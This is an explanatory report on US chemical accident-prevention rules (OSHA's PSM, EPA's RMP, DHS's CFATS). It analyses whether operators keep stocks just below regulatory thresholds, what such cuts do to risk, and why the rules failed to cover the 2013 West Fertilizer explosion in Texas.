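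The answers vary a good deal by industry. Waterworks and sewage plants account for 104 of the 273, or slightly fewer, since some sites appear under more than one industry. But 214 of these plants had stopped using regulated substances altogether. Kleindorfer and colleagues mention plants that replaced chlorine gas with another disinfectant. Of the 45 bottled-gas dealers that gave a reason, 22 had reduced their inventory.

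Farm suppliers were the largest group in the register, but only 28 of the 343 that gave a reason for leaving had cut their stock to below the threshold. Another 151 had shut the site, and 130 had given up the chemical, which was usually ammonia. Operators who cut their stock to avoid the paperwork are therefore easier to find among waterworks than farm suppliers, at least in the records of sites that had once filed a plan.

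The reasons that operators ticked are a little unreliable. Kleindorfer and colleagues read a sample of the comments written under "other" and thought that many of these sites could have ticked one of the listed reasons. One operator had switched from gas to liquid chlorine. Another wrote that the site had never had regulated products, which suggests that it had filed its original plan by mistake.

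A bigger problem is that many operators who stay below the limit never have to send the form. A site that has two covered processes and takes one below the threshold stays in the programme and sends EPA a revised plan. The thresholds had been public since 1994, so operators had plenty of time to cut stock before the first plans fell due in June 1999, and those who did had nothing to deregister from. A company that built a new site with a tank just small enough to stay under the threshold also had nothing to deregister from. The 273 therefore include some sites that may be nowhere near the limit, and leave out every site that has always been under it.

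EPA received 766 deregistration letters from 2021 to 2023, or about 255 a year, according to its *Risk Management Program Requirements and Petitions to Modify the List of Regulated Substances* (2025), a paperwork estimate that the agency prepared for the White House. This more recent estimate doesn't break the letters down by reason. If a fifth of the sites had reduced their inventory, as in 2004 and 2005, that would be about 50 sites a year out of more than 11,000.

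### What the falling number of filers means

The number of sites in the programme has fallen since it began. In 1999 and 2000, 15,145 sites filed plans, and in 2004 and 2005, 12,065 did. EPA's 2023 draft analysis counted 11,740 sites with current plans, and by August 2024 there were about 11,510. The comparison is rough because the first two numbers count plans filed over two years and the last two count plans in force, but the total fell by a fifth in the first five years and by only about 5 per cent over the next two decades.

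The early drop in listed sites is not good evidence that thousands of operators moved to just below the limit. Between the first and second rounds of filing, 4,307 sites disappeared from the list and 1,227 new ones joined. The totals in Kleindorfer and colleagues imply that about 2,586 of the missing sites had formally deregistered. Another 556 had sent EPA a correction or a new plan between the two rounds, and many of these were not yet due to file again. The remaining 1,165 had neither filed nor deregistered by the end of 2005. Some of them may have filed or deregistered later, and some may have been breaking the rule.

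Kleindorfer and colleagues thought the decline was about what one would expect after a major new regulation. Owners wanted to reduce the burden of complying. In a sample of companies, compiling the data for the filing took from 200 hours at some small firms to nearly 3,000 at some large sites. In the summary of their report, the researchers attribute much of the decline to owners who cut their inventories, or the concentration of their solutions, to below the thresholds. They add that many others switched to safer materials.

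Their own table fits the second half of that better than the first. Only a fifth of the sites with a recorded reason had reduced their inventory and kept using the chemical. Nearly twice as many had stopped using it, and more had closed than had cut back. Cutting back may have been more common before May 2004, when nobody was recording reasons, but the report has no evidence on that.

The researchers also warned against treating the smaller register as proof that the country held less of these chemicals. In 2003, members of the team visited companies in three states and found that staff disagreed about how to fill in the plan. Some did not know whether to include connected vessels or rail tank cars when they calculated the maximum amount on site. A site could therefore leave the register because its staff had changed how they counted. At the 10,446 sites that filed both times and stayed registered,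 inventories rose on average relative to the thresholds. Paul Orum, a consultant on chemical safety, similarly argued in 2022 that falling counts of high-hazard sites may not reflect real changes in safety.

The gap between EPA's forecast and the number of filings is much larger. In 1996, before the first plan arrived, EPA expected RMP to cover 66,060 sites, but fewer than a quarter of that number filed.

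A change in the law is part of the explanation. In August 1999 Congress exempted flammable fuels that a site holds to burn on site or sell at retail, which removed many propane users and dealers from RMP. PSM already excluded most fuel of this kind, so these sites would mostly have been in Program 2, the middle level of RMP. EPA had forecast 40,200 sites in Program 2, and 7,409 filed. But it had also forecast 25,500 sites in Program 3, and only 7,108 filed. The exemption probably explains much less of the Program 3 shortfall of more than 18,000 sites.

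EPA may have forecast too many sites. Some sites will have closed, and others should have filed but did not. Some operators will also have reduced their inventories below the threshold before the deadline, as OSHA had expected small businesses to do under PSM. The filings don't show how large each group was. If early avoidance was widespread, most of it would be in the gap between the forecast and the actual filings, and EPA's register would have no record of it.

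### How a test for bunching would work

Economists have a standard test for whether a size limit changes behaviour, and it doesn't rely on operators admitting that they avoid the limit. The researcher groups sites into narrow bands by the amount they hold and counts the sites in each band, then fits a smooth curve to the bands well away from the limit and extends it across the bands near the limit. If the limit makes no difference, the counts near it should lie close to the curve. If operators are avoiding it, there will be more sites just below the limit, and fewer just above it, than the curve predicts.

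Suppose a state has 39 cold stores with between 8,000 and 9,000 pounds of ammonia, and 30 with between 11,000 and 12,000. A straight line between those counts predicts 36 stores in the band just below the 10,000-pound threshold and 33 in the band just above it. If the actual counts are 55 and 14, there are 19 more stores than expected below the limit and 19 fewer above it. This would suggest that about 19 operators had kept their stock below the limit because of the rules.

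RMP data cannot show whether sites cluster just below the threshold, because sites below it do not file. A dip in the number of sites just above 10,000 pounds would suggest that some operators stay under the limit, but without data on the sites below, a researcher could not tell whether the missing sites had moved under the limit, closed, or never existed. OSHA keeps no register of sites covered by PSM.

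The best source is probably Tier II forms, the chemical inventories that sites file each year under the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act. The reporting thresholds for ammonia and chlorine are a few hundred pounds or less, far below the PSM and RMP thresholds, so a site with 9,900 pounds of ammonia should have filed one. EPA does not receive these forms, so a researcher would have to collect them state by state.

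The forms have weaknesses too. The Act requires operators to report the maximum amount on site during the year, which is the right quantity, but it lets them give it as a range. If a range runs from 5,000 to 9,999 pounds, inventories of 5,100 and 9,900 pounds look identical, which hides any bunching just below the limit. The test would therefore work only in states that collect actual weights. The forms also cover the whole site, while the thresholds apply to each process. A plant with two separate ammonia systems of 6,000 pounds each is below the limit in both, but the data would show 12,000 pounds.

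A second approach would use data from a state whose own accident-prevention programme starts at lower weights than the federal one, as California's does. The state register would then list sites on both sides of the federal threshold, along with the amounts they hold. But operators in such a state already have to run a safety programme, so they gain less by staying under the federal limit. Finding little bunching there would not rule out strong bunching in a state with no programme of its own.

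Chlorine is a poor chemical for testing whether operators deliberately stay below the RMP threshold. It often comes in one-ton cylinders, so a gap around the threshold could simply reflect the container size. Ammonia refrigeration is better because the amount in a system depends on the size of the building and can take almost any value. Even so, ammonia's threshold of 10,000 pounds is a round number, and some engineers will have designed to it for convenience. A careful study would check whether similar clusters appear at other round numbers where no rule applies.

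No study seems to have run this test on PSM or RMP. Public access to EPA's RMP data has also worsened. Until 2025, anyone could enter a zip code on an EPA web page and find nearby RMP sites, according to *Latest News* (2026) from Coming Clean, an advocacy group that wants stricter chemical rules. The loss of that page makes it harder to follow sites as they leave the programme, but makes little difference to a bunching study, which would need state records anyway.

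### What farms and factories did under similar rules

Researchers have studied other size-based rules more closely. Under the Clean Water Act, livestock farms face stricter requirements above certain numbers of animals, for example 2,500 pigs of 55 pounds or more. In an earlier paper, *Effects of Clean Water Act Regulations on Firm-Level Decisions in Agriculture*, the economists Sneeringer and Key explain why regulators like such limits. When a few large operations produce most of the output, a size limit can cover most production while the agency deals with only a few firms. But farms may shrink, grow more slowly or start smaller to avoid the rule.

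Sneeringer and Key (2011), in *Effects of Size-Based Environmental Regulations*, tested whether livestock farms stayed below the size limits in federal and state rules to avoid regulation. They used a regression-discontinuity design, which looks for a sudden break at a cutoff and assumes that farms slightly above and slightly below it would be much alike without the rule. They found statistical evidence of avoidance, mainly from farms that entered the business at sizes just below the limit.

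A new farm can choose the size of its barns before building them, and a company planning a cold store can likewise choose its refrigeration system. Designing a system to hold 9,500 pounds of ammonia is usually cheaper than reducing a working one from 10,500. If chemical sites behave like farms, most operators who avoid the rules have never registered with EPA, and its deregistration figures count only the smaller group who registered and later reduced their inventories.

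The effect will not be the same size for chemicals as for farms. A farmer who stays under a limit on pigs sells fewer pigs, but a cold store can often refrigerate the same amount of food with less ammonia, and a waterworks can treat the same amount of water by taking more frequent deliveries. Avoidance may therefore cost chemical users less, which would make it more common among operators whose needs fall near the threshold.

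More recent work on factories gives a clearer picture of bunching. The Clean Air Act puts heavier duties on a "major source", normally a plant with the potential to emit at least 100 tons of a pollutant a year. In *Size-Based Environmental Regulation*, Ozaltun, Shapiro and Walker (2025) gathered permit data on 46,348 facilities in nine states. Their results are preliminary, but they show plants piling up just below the limit. The economists also fitted a model in which each plant chooses its size knowing what the extra duties cost. The model implies that, apart from random variation, no plant would choose a potential to emit between 100 and about 124 tons a year.

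Ozaltun and colleagues also found that major sources face more enforcement, by about half a standard deviation on an index of inspections, violations and penalties. So a plant that stays under the limit avoids some supervision as well as the stricter standards. The same is probably true of a site that stays out of RMP, since it has no plan on file for EPA to review.

The Clean Air Act limit applies to what a plant could emit under its permit. Plants near the limit actually emitted only about a fifth of that amount, so a plant may be able to lower its potential emissions on paper while emitting nearly as much as before. A study of chemical inventories would have a similar problem. It could show that an unusual number of operators report 9,900 pounds of ammonia, but finding out how many stayed at that level all year would require checking delivery receipts and tank logs.

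## When a site drops below the limit, does the danger fall or move?

Chemical engineers use the term "inherently safer design" for removing a hazard instead of adding equipment to control it. Trevor Kletz, the British engineer who promoted the idea in the 1970s, summarized it as "what you don't have, can't leak". The first principle is to hold less of the dangerous substance.

Storing less of a chemical limits the damage when other precautions fail. If a relief valve sticks or an operator misses an alarm, a tank holding 5,000 pounds of ammonia can release at most 5,000 pounds. By this reasoning, a site that cuts its stock to get below a threshold has done what regulators hoped.

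Kleindorfer and colleagues treated sites that left RMP by reducing their stock below the thresholds, or by moving to unlisted chemicals, as evidence of the rule's positive effect and arguably a step towards less severe accidents. The argument is much stronger for the sites that stopped using the listed chemical. A waterworks that replaces chlorine gas with a bleach solution has no tank of gas left to rupture. A cold store that cuts its ammonia from 10,100 pounds to 9,900 also leaves the programme, but it could still release nearly as much ammonia as before.

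### Do sites with larger stocks have more accidents?

Every RMP plan includes a five-year history of accidents that caused deaths, injuries or other significant harm. In *Accident Epidemiology and the U.S. Chemical Industry*, Kleindorfer, Belke and colleagues (2003) called the plans one of the most ambitious environmental data projects any government had sponsored. In the first round of filings, 7.7 per cent of sites reported at least one accident.

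To relate accidents to quantity, the researchers gave each site a hazard score:

score = sum of log₂(Q / T) over all its listed chemicals

Q is the largest amount of a chemical on site, and T is its RMP threshold. A site with one chemical exactly at the threshold scores 0, and each doubling of that amount adds 1. A site with 20,000 pounds of ammonia scores 1, and one with 320,000 pounds scores 5.

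Kleindorfer and colleagues report that sites scoring below 5 had less than a 4 per cent chance of an accident over the five years. The chance was about 40 per cent for sites scoring between 50 and 150, and it approached 100 per cent at scores of 300 to 400. Worker injuries followed a similar pattern but levelled off at around 30 per cent in the middle of the range.

This supports the view that larger quantities of chemicals mean more accidents, but it is weak evidence about sites near the threshold. To score 50, a plant might need ten chemicals, each at 32 times its threshold. Plants like that are large and complicated. The chance of an accident also rose with the size of the workforce, from under 3 per cent at sites with fewer than ten employees to nearly 30 per cent at those with 1,000. Some of the apparent effect of quantity may therefore come from having more equipment and more people.

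A cold store with 10,000 pounds of ammonia and one with 300,000 both score below 5. If risk rose in a straight line from the group scoring below 5 to the group scoring 50 to 150, halving the stock of one chemical would lower the five-year chance of an accident by about 0.4 percentage points. Going from 10,000 pounds to 9,900 would lower it by roughly 0.005 percentage points. These estimates are extrapolations, since the data contain no sites below the threshold.

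### How much smaller is the accident?

A smaller stock should also make an accident less severe. Since blast distance grows roughly with the cube root of the mass that explodes, the area within it grows with the mass to the power of two-thirds. For a site that starts with 10,000 pounds, the effect of a cut looks like this:

| Stock after the cut (pounds) | Reduction in stock | Reduction in blast distance | Reduction in area |
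|---|---|---|---|
| 9,900 | 1% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| 9,000 | 10% | 3.5% | 6.8% |
| 5,000 | 50% | 21% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 54% | 78% |

The calculation assumes that the same share of the stock explodes each time. It also leaves out what happens to the chemical the site no longer holds.

Suppose a site moves half of its 10,000-pound stock of propane to a second site, and that an explosion of the full stock would have produced damaging pressure out to 100 metres. The original stock exposed 3.14 hectares. With half the stock at each site, the damaging pressure from an explosion would reach 79 metres. Each site therefore exposes 1.98 hectares, and the two together expose 3.96 hectares, 26 per cent more than the original. An explosion at either site would still do less damage than an explosion of the full stock.

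If each of the two stores is as likely to explode as the original was, the area that explosions damage in an average year also goes up by 26 per cent. For that area to stay the same, each store would have to be about 21 per cent less likely to explode than the original. The number of people at risk depends on where the second store is, for example in an empty field or next to a school.

Toxic clouds scale differently from explosions. In the simplest version of the dispersion model that OSHA used for its thresholds, a plume grows wider and deeper in proportion to the distance it has travelled, though real plumes spread less evenly. In the model, the concentration falls with the square of the distance, and the distance to any given concentration grows with the square root of the amount released. Halving the stock shortens that distance by 29 per cent and halves the exposed area. Two half-sized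 stores would therefore expose about the same total area as one full-sized store, whereas splitting a stock of explosives increases the total area.

All of this applies when a tank loses everything quickly. When gas escapes through a cracked valve or a worn hose, the rate depends mostly on the pressure and the size of the hole. A smaller stock would only make the leak end sooner.

### More deliveries, and stock in other people's tanks

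An operator who keeps less of a chemical but uses as much as before needs more frequent deliveries. Each time, somebody has to connect a hose, transfer the chemical and disconnect the hose, and any of those steps can go wrong.

The plant in the earlier example uses 2,000 pounds of ammonia a week and keeps 2,000 in reserve. Halving its order size cuts its peak stock from 10,000 pounds to 6,000 but doubles its deliveries from 13 a year to 26. If it instead orders 7,900 pounds at a time rather than 8,000, its peak falls to 9,900 pounds and it needs one extra delivery about every six years. This smaller cut adds almost no transfer risk and removes almost no storage risk.

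The larger cut involves a real trade. Suppose a bad transfer spills 200 pounds, while a ruptured tank loses its whole contents. Thirteen more deliveries a year mean thirteen more chances to spill 200 pounds, and in return a rupture at peak stock releases 4,000 pounds less. The average amount released in a year goes down only if the yearly chance of a rupture is more than about two-thirds of the chance of a spill during any one delivery:

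13 × 200 ÷ 4,000 = 0.65

Well-built pressure tanks very rarely rupture, while hoses and couplings wear out, so more frequent deliveries could easily raise the average number of pounds released. But pounds released are a crude measure of harm, because a 200-pound spill mainly threatens the driver and anyone working nearby, while a release of several thousand pounds could reach people in their homes. More frequent deliveries may make the public safer but increase the risk to the workers who handle the hose.

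A delivery container can also cause a very large accident. In October 1995, a rail tank car released poisonous and corrosive vapour at the Gaylord Chemical plant in Bogalusa, Louisiana. About 3,000 people had to leave the area and hospitals treated more than 4,700, according to Kleindorfer and colleagues. The accident accounted for about three-quarters of all the medical treatments that sites reported in the first round of RMP filings. Nothing suggests that the plant used the car to stay under a threshold, so the accident shows how bad such a release can be but not how often smaller stocks lead to one.

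When a site stores less of a chemical, the rest may be kept at a supplier's depot or a rented warehouse. This can be an improvement. A depot with 200,000 pounds of ammonia is already a covered site, and a few thousand more pounds barely change its risk, while the customer's neighbours are safer. Moving the chemical is worse if it goes to a warehouse that should have a safety programme but doesn't, like those EPA prosecuted in Rhode Island.

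Average stocks rose at the sites that stayed in RMP, and some of those chemicals may have come from sites that left. But growth in industry output over the same years could also explain the rise, and the remaining sites reported almost the same worst-case areas as before. Kleindorfer and colleagues had no shipment records, so they could not tell whether chemicals had moved between sites.

### What the safety programme was worth

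A site that drops out of both rules keeps the same pipes and valves, apart from any it removed to reduce its stock. But it no longer has to repeat its hazard analysis every five years, run an inspection programme or maintain an RMP emergency response plan. The operator may continue some of this work out of prudence or because an insurer insists. If not, any decline in safety will probably be gradual. Deregistering doesn't change a relief valve tested last month, but after ten years without a test the valve may not open.

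How much danger this adds depends on how many accidents the rules prevent, and the official estimates were largely guesswork. OSHA had predicted that PSM would cut accidents by 80 per cent within five years. When EPA assessed RMP in 1996, it thought this optimistic and assumed 50 per cent instead. It then assumed that RMP would halve the remaining accidents, for a total reduction of 75 per cent.

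Kleindorfer and colleagues could check part of this using the sites that filed in both rounds. Reported accidents fell by about as much as EPA had credited to RMP, which was 25 per cent of the original total. Most of the fall was in accidents that injured employees and contractors. Accidents with off-site consequences did not become less common, although the rule was meant to protect the public. The researchers thought that changes in what sites chose to report might explain some or all of the decline. They also had no comparison group of similar sites outside the programme, so even a real decline could have had other causes.

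The figures can still provide a rough estimate of how large a cut needs to be. Suppose the harm from an accident is proportional to the stock, and a safety programme prevents a fraction r of accidents. If the operator abandons the programme, accidents become 1 / (1 − r) times as frequent. To keep the expected harm the same, the operator has to reduce the stock to (1 − r) times its original size, a cut of r.

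If the programme prevented a quarter of accidents, a site with 10,000 pounds would have to remove 2,500 to keep the danger from rising when it left the programme. If the programme prevented 75 per cent, which is EPA's combined assumption, the site would have to remove 7,500. Removing 100 pounds is enough only if the programme prevented at most 1 per cent of accidents.

This estimate is rough, because harm does not rise in strict proportion to stock and few operators would abandon their whole safety programme. But large and small cuts differ enough that the conclusion holds even if the estimate is well off. A site that goes from 20,000 pounds to 4,000 is probably safer even if its programme lapses. One that goes from 10,000 to 9,900 is probably more dangerous, unless it keeps most of the programme running or the programme was doing very little.

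The same reasoning applies to a new site, but the comparison is with the plant the company would otherwise have built. If the limit leads the company to install a 9,500-pound ammonia system instead of a 10,500-pound one, the neighbours live near about a tenth less ammonia but go without whatever protection PSM and RMP would have given them.

### Accidents at sites outside the rules

RMP data do not show whether sites have more or fewer accidents after they drop below the threshold, because the accident histories include only releases from covered processes. Once a site has no covered process, it stops filing histories, so the data would not include an accident there the following year.

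A newer source does include such sites. The Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) is a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but does not regulate. Its rule *Accidental Release Reporting* (2020), in effect since March 2020, requires owners and operators to tell the board about an accidental release that causes a death, a serious injury or substantial property damage. JD Supra, a legal news site, notes that this applies even when the release is smaller than EPA's threshold quantity. CSB's *Incident Report Rule Form* page has the resulting data and four volumes of incident reports.

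A researcher would have to match each report with EPA's register to see whether the site was covered at the time, and with state inventory records to see how much it held. The amount held can't be worked out from the size of the release, since 500 pounds of ammonia could escape from a system holding 9,900 pounds or 90,000. To turn the matched reports into accident rates, the researcher would also need a count of all the sites below the threshold, which nobody seems to have.

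In any case, there may be too few accidents to detect a change in risk. Suppose 50 sites a year leave RMP by reducing their stock, which is a guess, and each has a 0.8 per cent chance of an accident per year, in line with the lowest group in the RMP data. If sites left at a steady pace, they would have about five accidents over five years. If losing the programme made accidents a third more common, they would have between six and seven. That increase would be indistinguishable from chance, and some of the accidents would be too minor to report to CSB.

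Comparing covered sites with uncovered ones would give larger numbers but could mislead. Within the RMP register, sites that were also subject to PSM had a much higher risk of accidents than the rest, and their size and hazard scores explained only about half of the difference. This is probably because more dangerous processes attract stricter rules. The same bias would make uncovered sites look safer than they would be if they had the chemicals and equipment of covered sites.

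A better study would follow the same sites, and the chemicals they gave up, before and after the sites dropped below the threshold. Neither Kleindorfer and colleagues nor the CSB, in its research on reactive chemicals, did this, and it is unclear whether anyone has.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's hazard investigation (CSB, 2002) covered reactive chemicals, which can heat up, decompose or explode when something goes wrong in a tank or reactor. It isn't evidence about small stocks. The board began the work after a runaway reaction burst a vessel at a Morton International plant in New Jersey in 1998. It examined 167 serious accidents that occurred over about 20 years and killed 108 people, according to CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Votes 5-0 to Recommend New OSHA, EPA*. Nearly 50 of the accidents affected the public, as the trade magazine ISHN reported in *Reactives need tighter regulation,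 says U.S. Chemical Safety Board*.

More than half of the 167 accidents involved chemicals that neither PSM nor RMP covered. These chemicals were not on the lists, so no threshold applied to them, and halving every threshold would not have brought any of them under the rules. PSM covered 137 listed chemicals plus flammables, and CSB counted only 38 that were listed because of their reactivity.

The figure of more than half leaves out accidents at sites that held a listed chemical in less than the threshold amount, so it cannot show whether sites just below a threshold are dangerous. EPA's enforcement cases against operators of small ammonia systems suggest that some of these sites are, though an agency naturally picks bad examples to prosecute.

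The Chemical Safety Board concluded that lists of chemicals were inadequate for regulating reactive hazards, because the danger often depends on what a chemical is mixed with and how a plant handles it. It asked OSHA to extend the Process Safety Management standard to hazardous combinations and conditions as well as individual substances. Fertilizer-grade ammonium nitrate was still not on OSHA's or the EPA's list in April 2013, when a stock of it exploded in West, Texas.

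## Why did the safety rules miss the West Fertilizer plant?

West, Texas, is a town of about 2,800 people, 80 miles south of Dallas. The West Fertilizer Company, at the edge of town, sold fertilizer, pesticides and basic equipment to farmers. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *West Fertilizer Company Fire and Explosion* (2016) describes in detail how the plant came to explode.

At about 7:29 p.m. on 17 April 2013, residents reported smoke coming from the company's fertilizer building. Volunteer firefighters laid 1,000 feet of hose from the nearest hydrant, but it fell about 700 feet short. The fire chief and his assistant were considering a full evacuation, though neither believed the fertilizer would explode. Some 20 minutes after the first reports, about 30 tons of fertilizer-grade ammonium nitrate (FGAN) detonated. The explosion killed twelve emergency responders and three members of the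 public and injured more than 260 people. It also damaged more than 150 buildings, including a nursing home and an intermediate school that was empty for the night. A railcar holding another 100 tons of FGAN tipped over but did not detonate.

FGAN is an oxidizer, so it feeds a fire, and it can detonate if it is hot, confined or contaminated. At West it was stored in plywood bins inside a wood-framed building with no sprinklers, next to a room full of seed. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that the wooden bins probably contaminated the FGAN during the fire and made it more sensitive. In January 2016 law enforcement was still considering faulty wiring, a short circuit in a golf cart, and arson as causes of the fire. That May the federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives announced that it had concluded someone set the fire deliberately. Storage rules matter whatever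 the cause, because they affect how far a fire can spread and what can mix with the fertilizer.

### How far above the limits the plant was

The West plant held several times the threshold amount under each of these rules, although people often cite it as a plant that stayed below a threshold.

| Rule | Chemical | Threshold (pounds) | Stock at West (pounds) | Multiple of threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
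| PSM | Ammonia | 10,000 | 34,000 | 3.4 |
| RMP | Ammonia | 10,000 | 34,000 | 3.4 |
| Local emergency planning | Ammonia | 500 | 34,000 | 68 |
| Chemical inventory reporting | Ammonium nitrate | 10,000 | 80,000–120,000 | 8–12 |
| CFATS security reporting | Ammonium nitrate | 2,000 | 80,000–120,000 | 40–60 |
| OSHA storage rule | Ammonium nitrate | 1,000 | 80,000–120,000 | 80–120 |

The figures for ammonium nitrate leave out the railcar.

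Nothing in the board's account suggests that the company managed its stocks with any threshold in mind. To get below the PSM and RMP thresholds, it would have had to cut its ammonia stock by about 24,000 pounds, or 71 per cent. It had held even more, 54,000 pounds, in 2006 and 2011. It had also registered the ammonia with EPA, which an operator trying to avoid regulators' attention would be unlikely to do.

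Lower thresholds would not have helped either. Even if OSHA had set its ammonia threshold at 100 pounds, PSM would not have covered the plant, because OSHA treated it as a retailer. Neither PSM nor RMP listed FGAN in any quantity. The company never filed the required security report, and OSHA hardly ever enforced its own storage rule for ammonium nitrate at fertilizer sites.

### The retail exemption

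PSM excludes retail facilities but does not define them. When OSHA issued the standard in 1992, it said retailers generally sell chemicals in small packages and containers, and gave a gasoline station as an example. OSHA broadened the exclusion in later letters and a compliance directive. By 2013 a site counted as retail if it earned more than half its income from direct sales to end users, a rule known as the 50 percent test. West Fertilizer counted as retail because it sold mainly to farmers, who were end users.

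The test depended on who the customers were, not on how much the seller stored. Suppose two depots each keep 34,000 pounds of ammonia in identical tanks. One earns 60 per cent of its income from farmers, and the other earns 60 per cent from dealers who resell the ammonia. Under the test, only the second depot had to follow PSM, although a burst tank would be equally dangerous at either. End users could also be large businesses that bought in bulk, not just individuals such as drivers filling their cars.

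Fertilizer trade groups later estimated that this reading of the exemption had kept more than 3,800 sites storing ammonia outside PSM. In EPA's records for 2004 and 2005, only 28 farm suppliers said they had left RMP by cutting their stock below its thresholds. The two numbers concern different rules, and the second is certainly incomplete, but the exemption probably kept far more farm suppliers out of PSM than cutting stock did. Most of the exempt sites would still have had RMP duties for their ammonia, as West did.

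The exemption put any site that qualified as a retailer outside PSM altogether. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board therefore concluded that PSM would not have applied to West's FGAN even if OSHA had listed the chemical.

### A safety plan for ammonia

RMP had no equivalent exemption for the ammonia, and the company filed its first plan in 1999. New owners took over the plant in 2004 and did not refile. EPA cited them in 2006, and they responded by hiring an insurance company to prepare a fuller programme, with a hazard review, operating procedures, maintenance, training and step-by-step instructions for responding to an ammonia release.

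The plant was in Program 2 of EPA's rule. If PSM had applied to the ammonia, the process would have been in Program 3, which requires a more demanding hazard analysis. OSHA's reading of "retail" therefore also exempted the company from that analysis.

The company named toxic releases, equipment failure and earthquakes as major hazards in its 2011 plan, but not fire or explosion. It reported no sprinklers or similar systems for the ammonia, and it considered only an ammonia leak when estimating harm beyond the site.

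The plan could lawfully leave out an FGAN explosion because RMP did not cover FGAN. Its omission of fire is harder to defend, even for a plan concerned only with ammonia. The two ammonia tanks stood just south of a wooden building full of fertilizer and seed, and a fire there could have threatened them. The explosion damaged the tanks, which were about 30 per cent full. The board thought a stronger blast could have released ammonia into the neighbourhood and killed more people.

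### Why neither list included FGAN

When OSHA chose which reactive chemicals PSM would cover, it used the National Fire Protection Association's ratings, which run up to 4 for the most reactive. It decided to include chemicals rated 3 or 4. FGAN was rated 3, but OSHA left it off the list, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board records no reason for the omission. OSHA considered adding FGAN in the late 1990s. According to the Board's preliminary findings of 2013, OSHA shelved the proposal in 2001. OSHA later cited "resource constraints and other priorities" as the reason.

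In 1993, EPA considered listing reactive substances with explosive properties, including oxidizers such as pure ammonium nitrate. It then put off the decision because it lacked an adequate technical basis for estimating the off-site effects of accidents involving unstable substances. EPA had looked into calculating how much energy a substance would release and comparing this with TNT. That method would work only for substances that detonate, and EPA thought many unstable substances probably would not.

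This was a reasonable difficulty for the whole class of reactive chemicals, but a weaker reason to leave out FGAN. Ammonium nitrate had already detonated in Oppau, Germany, in 1921 and in Texas City in 1947, with more than 500 deaths each time. EPA also had a rough yardstick in its old threshold for high explosives: 5,000 pounds for a pressure of 3 pounds per square inch at 100 metres. The intermediate school in West was about 168 metres from the explosion. By the cube-root rule for blast distance, the amount needed to produce the same pressure at the school is

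5,000 × (168 ÷ 100)³ ≈ 23,700 pounds

About 60,000 pounds of FGAN detonated. To produce that pressure at the school, it would have needed only about 40 per cent of the power of the same weight of high explosive. This is only a crude estimate, because FGAN is weaker than commercial explosives and its behaviour in a fire is hard to predict. But it suggests that EPA could have estimated the danger to neighbours well enough to consider FGAN separately from less familiar chemicals.

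EPA's 1998 decision to remove a class of high explosives from its list made no difference to West, because FGAN was not in that class. If EPA had listed FGAN with the same 5,000-pound threshold as those explosives, the plant's stock would have been 16 to 24 times the threshold.

Putting FGAN under RMP also faces a legal objection. The Clean Air Act defines an accidental release as an unanticipated emission into the air, and the Agricultural Retailers Association, a trade group, argued in 2014 that this definition does not fit a solid fertilizer. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board replied that EPA had already treated a blast as a kind of emission when it based its threshold for explosives on blast waves. This seems a good answer, since many high explosives are solids too.

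The board also argued that FGAN met the Act's three tests for listing a chemical, because an explosion could kill or seriously injure people, accidents had happened repeatedly, and many storage sites were close to the public. Of 40 sites registered to store FGAN in Texas in October 2015, 19 were within half a mile of a school, hospital or nursing home.

### The missing security report

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) introduced the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) in 2007. A site with a threshold amount of a listed chemical had to send DHS a form describing its holdings. DHS used the forms to pick out high-risk sites, which then had to prepare security plans and be inspected. West Fertilizer filed no form, and DHS did not know that it had fertilizer-grade ammonium nitrate (FGAN) until the explosion.

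The U.S. Chemical Safety Board compared the plant's estimated maximum of 120,000 pounds with a 2,000-pound threshold and found that it held about 60 times the limit. Press reports soon after the explosion put the figure at about 1,350 times. Both can be right as arithmetic, because they use different stocks and different thresholds:

120,000 ÷ 2,000 = 60

540,000 ÷ 400 = 1,350

The larger figure comes from the inventory form for 2012 that the company filed with local planners. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's preliminary findings, the company declared up to 270 tons (540,000 pounds) of ammonium nitrate on that form. The board's final estimate was that the fertilizer building held only 40 to 60 tons in April 2013.

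The 400-pound threshold applies to ammonium nitrate that contains more than 0.2 per cent combustible material and is packaged for transport. The 2,000-pound threshold applies to solid ammonium nitrate with at least 23 per cent nitrogen, which better describes FGAN, at about 34 per cent. The board's figure of 60 times the 2,000-pound threshold is therefore the better one for the building on the day of the explosion. Including the railcar would raise it to about 160 times, and the 2012 maximum would have been 270 times.

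As the board describes it, the 2,000-pound threshold also refers to transport packaging, but most of the fertilizer in the building lay loose in bins. DHS nevertheless told the company after the explosion that it had not complied. The company then filed a form, and DHS issued no citation.

Reporting on time might have made less difference than these multiples suggest. CFATS addresses theft and deliberate attack, and DHS had no authority to regulate conditions that could lead to an accidental detonation. The board thought an inspection or assistance visit might still have drawn attention to how the plant stored its FGAN. But by September 2015 DHS had received more than 50,000 forms and classed only 3,182 sites as high-risk. If DHS had not classed West as high-risk, the form might not have led to a visit.

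The missing report also left other agencies with less information. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Chemical Safety* (May 2014) that neither OSHA nor EPA required sites to report ammonium nitrate. At least 1,300 sites in 47 states had reported it to DHS by August 2013, but GAO could not determine the total number of sites with ammonium nitrate because of exemptions and other gaps in the data. In a follow-up post, *Chemical Safety One Year After Explosion in West, TX* (2014), GAO compared DHS's Texas records with those of two state agencies and repeated its advice that federal agencies and states share data.

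West Fertilizer reported its ammonia to the county's emergency planning committee and the fire department every year, and reported its ammonium nitrate for 2012, but the county's emergency plan did not mention the plant. County officials believed that an exemption for fertilizer held by retailers covered both chemicals. That exemption applies to inventory reports, not to emergency planning for ammonia. Under EPA's reading of the law, it also did not cover ammonium nitrate that the company intended to blend into custom fertilizers.

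### The storage rule that did apply

OSHA has had a rule for ammonium nitrate since 1971. It is section (i) of the Explosives and Blasting Agents standard, 29 CFR 1910.109, and covers sites that store more than 1,000 pounds. The rule requires adequate ventilation and limits the height of piles. Operators must keep ammonium nitrate in a separate building from combustible and contaminating materials, or behind a wall that resists fire for at least an hour. They may use wooden bins only if they protect the wood from soaking up the chemical.

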